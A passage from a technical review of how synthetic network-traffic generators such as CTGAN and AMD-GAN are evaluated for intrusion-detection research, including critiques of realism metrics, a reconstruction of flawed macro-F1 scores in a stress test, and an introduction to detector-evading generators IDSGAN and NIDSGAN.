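|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, original mix | 0.997 | 0.916 | 0.758 |
| CTGAN, balanced | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.414 |
| CopulaGAN, original mix | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.686 |
| CopulaGAN, balanced | 0.698 | 0.900 | 0.395 |

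The score for discrete columns, such as protocol, is an average of p-values from chi-squared tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the real and generated columns had the same distribution. Strickland and colleagues instead treat the score as the probability that the distributions are the same, but a score of 0.997 does not mean that a match is 99.7% certain.

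The score for numeric columns uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{gen}}(x)\big|,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of records with a value of at most *x*. If 80% of real flows last one second or less, but only 70% of generated flows do, then *D* is at least 0.10. The score is 1 − *D*, averaged over the columns, so CTGAN's 0.916 means an average gap of about 0.08.

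For the last test, the researchers mixed real and generated records and trained a logistic regression model to tell them apart. They define the score as 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. This cannot be quite right, because a score of 0.758 would then mean that the model did much worse than guessing, which gives an area of 0.5. The figures make sense if the software doubled the result, so that a score of 1 means the model was guessing. The area would then be 0.62 for CTGAN's original mix and 0.79 for its balanced set.

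### Why the balanced sets scored worse

Strickland and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the balancing itself probably caused it. User-to-root attacks make up one in 2,400 records in the real training data and one in five in the balanced sets, so even a perfect generator's output would no longer match the real data after balancing.

This effect could account for almost the whole drop in the last column. Suppose the balanced set consisted of flawless records, and a classifier could use only a record's class to guess whether it was generated. Its best strategy would be to rank user-to-root attacks as the most likely to be generated, followed by remote-to-local attacks, probes, denial of service and normal traffic. Given one record from each set, it would rank the balanced one higher 78.5% of the time, counting ties as half. That share is the area under the ROC curve, so flawless records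 would score 2 × (1 − 0.785), or 0.43. The actual scores were 0.41 and 0.39.

The scores for the discrete columns fit the same explanation. CTGAN's average score fell by 0.25, from 0.997 to 0.747. If that average covered the protocol, service, connection status and class, a complete mismatch in the class column alone would lower it by about that much.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the balanced records. Four of the five detectors trained on CTGAN's balanced set separated real attacks from normal traffic better than the same detectors trained on real records.

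The high scores of the original-mix sets are equally weak evidence that CTGAN can imitate rare attacks. With the original proportions, 200,000 records include only about 83 user-to-root attacks, and all 83 could be nonsense without noticeably changing any score. Checking them would require a comparison with real user-to-root attacks that the generator had not trained on. By the paper's class counts, NSL-KDD's test set has only 67 of these, which is enough to find large faults but not subtle ones.

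### Matching columns and impossible rows

CopulaGAN matched the individual columns better than CTGAN did, yet the classifier found its records easier to spot. This can happen because column scores ignore how values combine within a row. Here is a small made-up example:

| Row | Backward packets | Backward bytes | Largest backward packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bytes |
| Real 2 | 2 | 300 | 200 bytes |
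| Real 3 | 4 | 1,709 | 1,460 bytes |
| Generated 1 | 0 | 300 | 1,460 bytes |
| Generated 2 | 2 | 1,709 | 0 bytes |
| Generated 3 | 4 | 0 | 200 bytes |

Each column has the same three values in the real and the generated rows, so every column score is perfect. But none of the generated rows could occur. The first has 300 bytes but no packets, the second has 1,709 bytes although its largest packet is empty, and the third has no bytes although one of its packets carried 200 bytes.

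Correlations do expose the problem here. In the real rows, flows with more packets always have more bytes, so the rank correlation is 1, while in the generated rows it is −0.5. But the correlations reveal the problem only because every row is badly wrong. If 1% of the rows were impossible, or if all the byte rates were off by 3%, as in the earlier example, the correlations would hardly change.

Averaging over many pairs of columns can also hide a serious error. In *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection*, Sánchez-Carballo, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez (2026) trained CTGAN on a flood of TCP traffic. The median error in its correlations was 0.01, but the largest was 0.95, which means CTGAN had almost lost, or invented, a relationship between two columns.

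Other measures compare whole records. *Synthetic flow-based cryptomining attack generation through Generative Adversarial Networks* cuts the range of each column into intervals, which divides the space of possible records into boxes. One of its measures takes the difference between the share of real records and the share of generated records in each box, and adds up these differences. The other, the Jaccard index, divides the number of boxes that contain both kinds of record by the number that contain either. This was feasible because the data had only four columns. With ten intervals per column, four columns give 10,000 boxes, but forty would give 10⁴⁰, nearly all of them empty.

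For wider tables, Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here *x* and *x′* are real records, *y* and *y′* are generated ones, and *k* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, a real record is on average as similar to a generated record as to another real one, and the terms cancel. The measure uses all columns but averages over records, so a few impossible rows have little effect on it. A small error in one column out of a hundred also has little effect.

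### Classifiers that look for generated records

A classifier trained to separate real from generated records can in principle use any difference between them, including differences nobody thought to measure, but how much it finds depends on the type of classifier. Strickland and colleagues used logistic regression, which scores each record by a weighted sum of its columns. If every column has the same average in both datasets, the best it can do is give every record the same score. It would therefore do no better than guessing on the six rows above, even though half of them are impossible.

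In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) ran this test with two classifiers. They trained eleven generators on about 170,000 records from four merged datasets, with 43 types of attack. On records from the better of their two versions of CTGAN, logistic regression had an area under the curve of 0.51, close to guessing, while a random forest reached 0.64. Someone who saw only the logistic regression result would have concluded that the generated records were indistinguishable from real ones.

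A strong classifier can be too sensitive to small differences. If a generator writes packet counts as 6.98 instead of 7, the classifier will separate the datasets perfectly, even though the rounding error might not affect a detector. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the fault is this minor or a serious one.

### Training on generated records, and the reverse

The cryptomining study offers good evidence that generated records can be useful for training without being realistic. Cryptomining attacks secretly use other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. The researchers recorded traffic from these attacks and from ordinary web, video and file-sharing use in a laboratory at the telecoms company Telefónica. They trained one Wasserstein GAN on about 400,000 normal records and another on about 4,000 attack records.

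They saved many versions of both generators during training. For each experiment, they paired versions of the two, trained a random forest on the output and tested it on real traffic:

| Source of the training records | F1 on real traffic |
|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0.962 |
| Generators with the best F1 scores in earlier trials | 0.951 |
| Generators picked at random | 0.936 |
| Generators with the best Jaccard index | 0.884 |
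| Generators with the smallest differences between boxes | 0.869 |
| A separate bell curve for each column | 0.732 |
| Generators modified to avoid negative values | 0.649 |

The generators whose output was closest to the real distribution produced worse training data than generators picked at random. This may be partly luck, because the researchers drew 20 pairs for each method and reported the best. But when they tracked individual generators during training, the similarity measures kept improving while the F1 score stayed roughly level.

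The ordinary generators sometimes produced negative values for quantities that cannot be negative, such as byte counts. When the researchers changed the output layer to prevent nearly all of these values, the F1 score fell from 0.936 to 0.649 (last row). The modified detector missed fewer attacks but raised far more false alarms. The F1 score did not reflect whether the records were possible, as in the earlier comparison of ordinary CTGAN with a version that never breaks the rules.

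When the cryptomining researchers made the remark quoted earlier, that "very clumsy" records can fool a detector, they were criticising earlier researchers who had deceived one with generated denial-of-service attacks without checking the quality of those attacks. The cryptomining researchers did not test this claim, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a detector that recognises floods mainly by their byte rate will label a generated flood with a low byte rate as benign, even if the record is impossible because it has bytes but no packets.

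One can also reverse the procedure by training a classifier on real records and testing it on generated ones. Zarkadis and Douligeris did this with a random forest that had 95.6% recall on real test records. Its recall was 96.5% on CTGAN's records, which they took as a sign of good quality, and 0.02% on records from PATE-CTGAN, a version of CTGAN that adds privacy protection.

This is the same procedure as a stress test. Zarkadis and Douligeris reasonably blamed PATE-CTGAN for the 0.02%, because the classifier had done well on real records and another random forest could perfectly separate PATE-CTGAN's output from real traffic. Someone who ran only the stress test could have reported the same number as a disastrous failure of the detector.

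A generator can score high on the reverse test without producing varied records. One that repeated a single easily recognised attack a thousand times would score 100%.

### Copies, outliers and rules

Copying real records is the easiest way to pass most of these checks. *Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* includes random oversampling, which duplicates records, among its twelve methods. On NSL-KDD, the duplicates matched the distribution of every column, kept the correlations and gave a training F1 score of 0.9998, higher than any neural generator's. They would be worthless for a stress test, since the detector may have trained on the same records.

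Researchers look for copying by measuring how close each generated record is to real ones. Zarkadis and Douligeris used a nearest-neighbour score, which is usually the distance to the nearest real record divided by the distance to the second nearest. A low ratio means a generated record is unusually close to one real record. CTGAN scored 0.61 against the training data and 0.72 against the test data. A difference that large suggests that CTGAN partly memorised its training records. Their other leading generators had almost the same scores.

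A record far from all the real ones is harder to interpret, because distance does not distinguish a plausible variation on the attack, which a stress test needs, from an impossible record.

The remaining option is to check each row against rules, but many researchers use only very simple ones. Zarkadis and Douligeris checked that each column had the right data type and that its values stayed within the real range, and CTGAN scored 100%. The three impossible rows in the table above would also score 100%. A rule that backward bytes require backward packets would catch only the first. A row can also satisfy every rule and still have the wrong label, as with the SQL injection that contained no data from the client.

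Strickland and colleagues report neither a rule check nor a distance to the nearest real record. Their scores don't show how many of the 100,000 rows in each balanced set are possible, or how many are near-copies of the 52 real user-to-root attacks. NSL-KDD's own traffic is simulated, so even a copy that passed every check would be only as realistic as that simulation.

### CTGAN against newer generators

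CTGAN now ranks in the middle among generative models for traffic data. The similar CopulaGAN usually does at least as well, and the best diffusion models do better on most attacks. But the ranking changes with the attack and the measure, and some of the comparisons have problems.

The journal version of *Architectural Selection Framework*, published in December 2025, compares twelve methods on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017. The researchers trained classifiers to separate normal traffic from attacks and repeated each test 20 times. These are the results for six of the methods:

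| Generator | F1, NSL-KDD | NSL-KDD columns with a different distribution | F1, CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.981 | 23% | 0.972 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.977 | 8% | 0.976 |
| CTGAN | 0.969 | 8% | 0.961 |
| Bayesian network | 0.958 | 0% | did not run |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.372 | 99% | 0.475 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | not given (accuracy 0.51) | 98% | did not run |

The study recommends CTGAN and CopulaGAN for their balance of usefulness and similarity, though its figures show that CopulaGAN is the better choice. The similarity results are less precise than they look because the researchers compared plotted curves and heatmaps instead of setting a numerical limit for each column.

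The study's further conclusion that diffusion models are impractical for large traffic datasets goes too far. Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues trained the same diffusion model, TabDDPM, on about 840,000 flood records in ten minutes, while CTGAN took more than eight hours on the same data. TabDDPM's result on NSL-KDD, an accuracy of 0.51, is what one would expect from guessing, so it more likely reflects a poor configuration than a basic flaw in diffusion.

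Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues trained a separate generator for each attack on internet-connected devices, and compared the output with real records that they had held back. Their own model, LaDIS, compresses each record with an autoencoder, applies diffusion to the compressed version and then decodes the result. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy, where lower is better:

| Attack | CTGAN | TVAE | TabDDPM | LaDIS |
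|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP flood | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mirai botnet flood | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Operating-system scan | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| ARP spoofing (a man-in-the-middle attack) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

CTGAN did best of the four models on the TCP flood, where a neural network trained to spot generated records had an area under the curve of only 0.56. It did worst of the four on the Mirai flood, where the area was 0.99. A researcher who had validated CTGAN on only one of these floods could therefore have been badly wrong about the other.

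LaDIS did best on three of the four attacks, but its designers ran the comparison and tried more settings for it than for the other models. On the TCP flood, its records covered only 40% of the variety in the real ones, compared with 97% for CTGAN. A stress test with those records would have left out many forms of the attack.

Zarkadis and Douligeris compared two versions of CTGAN using SDV's quality report, which averages column and correlation scores. A basic version scored 75.8%, while a version with the Gaussian-mixture encoding scored 98.9%. TVAE scored 83.2%. It may therefore be important for studies that use CTGAN to specify the version.

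Two other generators, a diffusion model built from decision trees and a small language model called DistilGPT2, scored 99.9%. Both also passed a test of how the columns vary together, which CTGAN failed. However, these two very different models had identical precision and recall in both the training test and the reverse test, and their class proportions differed from the real ones by the same amount to seven digits. This suggests that a shared step in the software determined much of their output, so it would be premature to conclude from these numbers that language models are better than CTGAN at generating attacks.

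Researchers still choose CTGAN for its general reputation. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers it to variational autoencoders because of its "superior fidelity" on imbalanced tables that mix numbers and categories. The NSL-KDD column distributions support that view, but the discrepancies for individual attacks do not, since TVAE's was lower than CTGAN's on three of the four.

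The evidence on Bayesian networks is also mixed. In *A Tale of Two Methods*, Schoen, Blanc and colleagues (2024) found that Bayesian networks outperformed GANs at generating flow records, but they studied only legitimate traffic. Their result is relevant to the benign records in a test dataset, but it does not show which method is better at producing attacks, for which the generator may have only a few dozen examples.

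The comparisons above leave out many recent diffusion and language models because they do not produce flow records. *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025) lists CTGAN and CopulaGAN as flow-level generators and many other GANs as packet-level ones. NetDiffusion, one of the models in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025), represents packet headers as images and produces new ones with an image generator. Transformer models treat the bytes of a packet much like words in a text. If a program such as CICFlowMeter computed the flow records from generated packets, the totals, means and rates would agree with one another, but the packets themselves could still be invalid.

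## A stress test that floods detectors with rare attacks

Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues built a generator called AMD-GAN (adaptive manifold-decoupled GAN) and used its records to stress-test four detectors. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest's macro F1 score fell from 0.995 on real traffic to 0.087 when generated botnet flows made up 90% of the test, though even a perfect detector would probably have scored no more than 0.286 on that test. The random forest did miss most of the botnet flows, possibly because they were unrealistic.

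### One generator for each class

AMD-GAN is a set of Wasserstein GANs with gradient penalties, one for each class of traffic. The botnet generator, for example, trains only on botnet flows, which are connections between infected machines and whoever controls them. To build a test, the researchers choose how many records to take from each generator and combine the records. Each record gets the class label of the generator that produced it, which avoids a problem with CTGAN, where users can request one class and get another.

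The researchers reject a single conditional generator because benign traffic would dominate its training, the same problem described earlier for user-to-root attacks. They count 2,272,895 benign flows and 1,966 botnet flows in CIC-IDS2017, so fewer than one in three random batches of 500 would contain a botnet flow. They expect mode collapse and also what they call class leakage, in which generated attacks take on the byte counts and timings of benign traffic.

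This is a good argument against a generator that trains on random batches, but CTGAN doesn't do that. With these class counts, its logarithmic rule would pick a botnet flow about 10% of the time when it samples by class. The researchers group CTGAN with the designs they criticise, but the only one of those they tested was a simpler conditional GAN. They trained it for 4,000 updates in 3.6 minutes, compared with 410,000 updates in 4 hours and 47 minutes for AMD-GAN. AMD-GAN's records were much closer to the real ones, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the classes and how much from the extra training.

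Using a separate generator for each class also has a drawback. The botnet generator never trains on benign traffic, so its training doesn't penalise it for altering a botnet flow so much that it becomes an ordinary connection. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem on UNSW-NB15, where the classes overlap heavily and separate generators may blur the boundaries between them.

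### Different settings for rare classes

A critic trained on a small class can memorise the records in that class. It then rewards the generator for producing records close to them and penalises everything else. AMD-GAN's settings vary with the size of the class, which is meant to prevent this.

The researchers argue that the number of records needed to learn how columns vary together grows with the square of the number of columns, *d*. They therefore set two thresholds, at 0.8*d*² and 3.5*d*² records. They give *d* = 78 for CIC-IDS2017, which puts the thresholds at 4,868 and 21,294:

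| Setting | Large classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in CIC-IDS2017 | Benign, denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scan | Brute force | Web attack, botnet |
| Records per batch | 128 | 32 | 16 |
| Generator updates | 15,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Critic updates per generator update | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight of the gradient penalty | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of added noise | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
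| Copies of each record | 1 | 10 | 20 |

A heavier gradient penalty stops the critic's score from rising steeply around individual records. Fewer critic updates keep the critic from improving too much faster than the generator. The noise is added to the real records before the critic scores them, so it never gets exactly the same record twice.

Even with these precautions, the botnet critic receives each of the 1,966 records almost 500 times during training, while the benign critic receives each of its records about four times.

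It is harder to explain why the copies helped. In the published procedure, each critic update uses a random batch, so copying every record 20 times should hardly change what the critic receives. Yet the researchers report that without the copies, the generated botnet records' average distance from the real ones rose from 0.009 to 0.155. The code may differ from the published procedure. The researchers also depart from their own rule by using the rare-class training settings for shellcode in UNSW-NB15, although its 2,102 records make it a medium class for that dataset.

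The researchers add the noise to the real records but not to the generated ones, so a generator that succeeds completely will reproduce the noisy data. AMD-GAN treats port numbers and the four parts of an IP address as continuous values scaled from −1 to 1. If the ports in a class span the full range from 1 to 65,535, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 typically changes a port number by several hundred. The noise is also independent in each column, so it disturbs exact relations such as the one between total bytes, packet count and mean packet size.

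After generation, the software rounds whole-number columns and clips values to their legal ranges. Each part of an IP address must lie between 0 and 255, for example, and counts cannot be negative. These steps do not restore the original port or make the columns consistent with one another.

### The realism scores

The researchers measured realism mainly with the Wasserstein distance, which they calculated separately for each column after rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1. They call any distance below 0.01 excellent. The average for CIC-IDS2017 was 0.009, and its worst class scored 0.031. The averages were similar for the other two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and Edge-IIoTset.

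Whether 0.009 is small enough depends on the column. If flow durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, it corresponds to an average shift of about 1.1 seconds, four times the length of the harmless web visit described earlier. For a port column that spans the full range, it is about 590 port numbers. Taking logarithms first would change these figures, but a small average distance could still be large for the values a detector uses. The maximum mean discrepancy, which covers all columns together, averaged 0.013 on CIC-IDS2017 and reached 0.079 for the worst class.

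None of the generated CIC-IDS2017 flows exactly matched a training flow. For 66% of the generated botnet flows, the nearest real flow was in the training set rather than the test set. The researchers put 70% of the real flows into the training set, so if they compared against both sets in full, a generator that had memorised nothing would score about 70%. They treat 50% as ideal, which would make 66% a mild sign of memorisation.

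They also trained a random forest on real traffic and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each column contributed to a classifier's output, to find which columns it relied on. Nine of the ten most important columns in CIC-IDS2017 were the same for real and generated flows. The researchers overstate this result when they take it as strong evidence that AMD-GAN has captured how the protocols work, because the classifier can rely on the same columns in both cases even when the generated values in those columns are wrong.

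### Four artificial traffic mixes

For the stress test, the researchers trained four detectors on real traffic and did not retrain them. Two were the random forest and logistic regression. The third, k-nearest neighbours, labels a flow according to the most similar training flows. The fourth, LightGBM, builds decision trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

They then created four traffic mixes for each dataset. The paper gives totals and rounded percentages, which imply these numbers for CIC-IDS2017:

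| Test | Benign flows | Attack flows |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced attacks | 10,000 | 2,000 of each of the six types |
| Botnet surge | 5,000 | 50,000 botnet |
| Denial-of-service flood | 5,000 | 40,000 denial of service, 40,000 distributed denial of service |
| Scarce benign traffic | 1,000 | 10,000 of each of the six types |

The macro F1 scores fell in every test:

| Detector | Real traffic | Balanced attacks | Botnet surge | Flood | Scarce benign |
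|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.865 | 0.087 | 0.419 | 0.762 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.873 | 0.152 | 0.400 | 0.781 |
| LightGBM | 0.714 | 0.590 | 0.024 | 0.402 | 0.483 |
| Logistic regression | 0.641 | 0.590 | 0.025 | 0.383 | 0.486 |

The tests on the other datasets followed the same pattern, with shellcode in place of botnet traffic on UNSW-NB15 and ransomware in its place on Edge-IIoTset. LightGBM's score on Edge-IIoTset fell from 0.927 to 0.018, the largest drop in any of the tests. The researchers say they chose the rarest class in each dataset, but Edge-IIoTset has 10,925 ransomware records, about ten times as many as it has for operating-system fingerprinting or man-in-the-middle attacks.

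Some of the published results also look like errors. LightGBM's score falls by exactly 0.604 in the balanced test on both UNSW-NB15 and Edge-IIoTset, and logistic regression's falls by 0.087 on both. On UNSW-NB15, the 0.604 drop would leave LightGBM with a score of 0.026 in the balanced test, compared with 0.381 when benign traffic was scarce, although both tests contain the same attack types in equal numbers.

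Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues consider an attacker who floods a network with variations on a known but rare attack. They state that their tests do not simulate new attacks. They conclude that, for detectors trained on imbalanced traffic in general, near-perfect benchmark scores can hide "complete vulnerability" to such a flood.

### Changing the mix without changing the detector

A detector's decision boundaries change only when someone retrains it, so a flood alone does not collapse them, contrary to what the researchers suggest. Each of the four detectors classifies one flow at a time, so its label for one botnet flow does not depend on how many others are in the test. Testing with 50,000 generated flows instead of 500 measures the same recall more precisely. The quantity could matter if a flood overloaded the machine running the detector, or if the records contained columns that count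 recent connections, as in NSL-KDD. This experiment did not test either possibility.

As in the earlier brute-force example, though, the mix affects precision, and through it macro F1. Suppose a detector always catches 90% of botnet flows, labels the other 10% benign, and mistakes 0.1% of benign flows for botnet traffic. Here are its results on an ordinary mix and on the mix in the botnet surge:

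| | Ordinary mix | Botnet surge |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | 99,000 | 5,000 |
| Botnet flows | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Botnet flows labelled benign | 100 | 5,000 |
| Benign flows labelled botnet | 99 | 5 |
| Precision, botnet | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Precision, benign | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 over the two classes | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The detector's error rates are the same in both columns, but its macro F1 score falls by 0.14. Precision for the benign class is only 0.50 in the surge because the 5,000 missed attacks outnumber the 4,995 benign flows labelled correctly. An operator would have good reason to worry about the flows that raised no alert. But the detector would also have raised 45,000 correct alerts, so the operator would be unlikely to overlook the attack.

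### Scores that include absent classes

The random forest scored 0.419 on the denial-of-service flood, although a classifier trained on real traffic recognised 99% or more of AMD-GAN's flows from both attack types. The mix cannot explain this low score, which probably arose because the researchers averaged over all seven classes when only three were in the test.

The paper does not state which classes the average includes, but one can reconstruct the rule from the published numbers. With *K* classes in the average and only *m* of them in the test, the absent classes contribute zero, so

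$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k} \le \frac{m}{K}.$$

A perfect detector would therefore score 3/7, or 0.429, on the flood. The four detectors scored between 0.383 and 0.419. In the botnet surge, which has two classes, the maximum is 2/7, or 0.286. Across the three datasets, the researchers report 24 scores for tests that lack some classes, and none exceeds the maximum for its test.

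The scores in the botnet surge are further evidence. A detector that labelled every flow benign would have a benign precision of 5,000/55,000 and a recall of 1, for a benign F1 score of 0.167. Its average F1 would be 0.024 over seven classes, or 0.083 over the two classes in the test. LightGBM scored 0.024 and logistic regression 0.025, so both must have missed practically every generated botnet flow.

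Researchers can use this averaging rule without choosing it, because it is the default in the widely used software library scikit-learn. The library includes a class in the average if the detector assigns even one flow to it. In a test of 85,000 flows, one denial-of-service flow mistaken for a port scan would add a zero for port scans to the average.

Averaging only over the classes in each test gives very different results for the random forest:

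| Test | Classes in the test | Maximum possible | Reported score | Average over classes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, botnet surge | 2 of 7 | 0.286 | 0.087 | 0.30 |
| CIC-IDS2017, flood | 3 of 7 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.98 |
| UNSW-NB15, shellcode surge | 2 of 7 | 0.286 | 0.181 | 0.63 |
| UNSW-NB15, flood | 3 of 7 | 0.429 | 0.090 | 0.21 |
| Edge-IIoTset, ransomware surge | 2 of 15 | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.79 |
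| Edge-IIoTset, flood | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.96 |

The random forest handled two of the three floods almost perfectly, although the researchers report severe damage from all of them. The ransomware result, published as a fall of 0.744, becomes a respectable 0.79. The scores for the botnet surge and the UNSW-NB15 flood remain low and need another explanation.

A second calculation supports this reconstruction. The researchers separately measured how often a classifier trained on real traffic gave a generated flow the right label. If one applies those rates to the flows in each CIC-IDS2017 test, counts every miss as benign and averages over seven classes, the results are close to the random forest's scores:

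| Test | Calculated | Reported for the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced attacks | 0.89 | 0.865 |
| Botnet surge | 0.10 | 0.087 |
| Flood | 0.42 | 0.419 |
| Scarce benign traffic | 0.78 | 0.762 |

The balanced test and the one with scarce benign traffic both contain all seven classes, and the calculation uses the same recognition rates for both. The difference between 0.89 and 0.78 therefore comes entirely from the proportions of the classes.

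The averaging also undermines the paper's practical advice. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend adding simpler linear models to tree-based detectors because logistic regression usually lost fewer points, but it also had a lower score to begin with. A company that followed the advice would be adding a detector that scored lower than both the random forest and k-nearest neighbours in all twelve tests.

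### Why the detector missed the botnet flows

Apart from the score, the random forest had a real problem with generated botnet flows. Its 0.087 implies that it recognised about a quarter of them, if it labelled the rest benign. The separate measurement, which used 100 generated flows per class, gave a similar figure:

| Generated class | Correctly recognised | Noise added in training |
|---|---|---|
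| Benign, denial of service, port scan | 100% | None |
| Distributed denial of service | 99% | None |
| Brute force | 96% | 0.02 |
| Web attack | 73% | 0.03 |
| Botnet | 31% | 0.03 |

The random forest seems to have been much better at recognising real botnet flows. Its macro F1 over seven classes was 0.995, so the seven F1 scores add up to 6.965. The other six scores can total at most 6, so the botnet score must be at least 0.965, which means the detector caught at least 93% of the real botnet flows.

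This bound depends on the 0.995 being right. Elsewhere in the paper, random forests trained on the unaltered CIC-IDS2017 data score 0.97 and 0.82. A detector could score 0.82 even if it missed every real botnet flow. LightGBM may have missed them all from the start, since its 0.714 on real traffic is what a detector would score if it classified five classes perfectly and missed the other two entirely.

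Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues blame the detector. They think that training on so few botnet flows taught it to recognize only a very narrow range of them, and that most of the generated variations fall outside that range. This is plausible because the real botnet flows come from a staged attack in one laboratory, so they probably resemble each other more than flows from different botnets would. A detector could score almost perfectly on flows from the same attack and still miss a botnet that used another port or contacted its controller less often.

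Alternatively, many of the generated flows may not be realistic botnet traffic. The researchers measured overlap, which appears to be the share of generated flows that fall in regions occupied by real ones, and coverage, which appears to be the share of real flows that have generated ones nearby. On CIC-IDS2017, overlap was 0.32 and coverage was 0.36. Both seem low for records with excellent column scores.

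These figures are inconclusive, though, because they combine all seven classes and the researchers do not report the same measure for two samples of real traffic, which might also score well below 1. The figures also do not predict which records a detector will recognise. UNSW-NB15 had the highest overlap of the three datasets (0.63) but the lowest rate of correct recognition (46%). Its classes resemble each other closely, so a detector can mislabel a generated flow that is close to many real ones. This may also explain why the random forest did poorly in the UNSW-NB15 flood, recognising none of the generated denial-of-service flows and 5% of the "generic" attacks.

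The distance to the nearest real flow points more specifically to the botnet generator. Its flows were on average 1.60 from the nearest training flow, the largest distance for any class in CIC-IDS2017. If the columns were scaled from −1 to 1, this equals an error of about 9% of the range in each of the 78 columns. But generated port scans were almost as far away, at 1.33, and the classifier recognised all of them. Interpreting the 1.60 would require knowing how far real botnet flows in the test set are from those in the training set.

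The noise is another reason to suspect the generator. On CIC-IDS2017, the classifier recognised nearly all flows from generators trained without noise, and the fewest from those trained with the most noise. However, the classes trained with the most noise are also the rarest, so the same pattern would appear if the detector were too narrow. Noise also can't be the only cause of poor recognition. On Edge-IIoTset, the classifier recognised only 13% of generated cross-site scripting attacks, which inject a malicious script into a web page, even though their generator was trained without noise.

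The researchers also acknowledge that a generated flow may have an invalid combination of TCP flags, a port that does not fit the application, or a duration, packet count and bit rate that are inconsistent with each other. They expect a system that inspects packets using fixed rules to spot some of these faults. They do not report how many of the missed botnet flows had one.

Both explanations could be partly right. For generated botnet flows, the three columns that mattered most to the random forest were the first part of the source address, the destination port and the second part of the source address. Suppose the infected machines in the laboratory all had addresses beginning with 192.168, and the detector learned to look for them. A generator that produces continuous numbers might write 188.171 instead. The detector would then miss the flow, both because it had learned the laboratory's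 addresses instead of the botnet's behaviour and because the generator had invented an address that no machine on that network had. The miss would not show how well the detector handles a botnet that behaves differently.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest control would repeat the botnet surge with real flows. A tester could draw 50,000 flows, with repeats, from the real botnet flows held back for testing and mix them with 5,000 benign ones. With 93% recall and the same averaging over seven classes, the random forest would score about 0.24. The drop from 0.995 to that score would come from the mix and the averaging, and any further drop to 0.087 would come from replacing real flows with generated ones. This test would isolate the effect of the generated flows but would not show whether they were realistic.

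Two further tests would be almost as easy. The first is to run the detector on botnet flows from a version of AMD-GAN without noise, which its designers already built to study how noise affects training. If the detector recognised far more of these flows, the noise would be the likely cause of many of the misses. The second is to remove IP addresses and ports from the data, then retrain both the generators and the detectors. A large rise in recognition would suggest that the detector had relied on details of the laboratory network that the generator failed to copy. If recognition stayed near 31%, the problem would lie in the timing, size or flags of the flows.

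Showing that the detector is too narrow would require new real traffic. Someone could run the same botnet software in a laboratory with different ports, addresses and intervals between connections, and compute the flow records with the same program that produced the originals. If the detector missed these flows too, the researchers' explanation would be right. If it caught nearly all of them, the problem would more likely be the generated flows, at least for the kinds of variation in the new recording.

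A tester could also start from the generated flows that the detector missed and use the known equations to remove those with contradictory totals and rates. For a sample of the rest, the tester could try to build a real exchange of packets that has the same statistics and in which an infected machine still receives and carries out a command. Only flows that passed this test would count as missed attacks.

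## IDSGAN and NIDSGAN: generators trained against a detector

CTGAN and AMD-GAN learn only from recorded traffic, without using the detector under test. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, described a generator that changes some fields of a recorded attack and is rewarded during training when a detector labels the result benign. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, objected to several parts of this design and built their own version. Other researchers have since adapted CTGAN to evade detectors.

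| | CTGAN | IDSGAN | NIDSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's input | Random numbers and a requested category | A recorded attack and random numbers | A recorded attack |
| Generator's output | A new record | New values for some fields | Small changes to some fields |
| What the second network learns | To tell real records from generated ones | To imitate the detector | To tell real attacks from altered ones |
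| Detector's part in training | None | Labels the altered records | Scores the altered records, in person or through a copy |

IDSGAN and NIDSGAN search for records that the detector gets wrong, so a 99% miss rate measures how well the search worked rather than the share of ordinary attacks the detector would miss. That rate also depends on which changes the researchers allowed, and most of the disagreement about these systems concerns that choice.

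### How IDSGAN learns from a detector's labels

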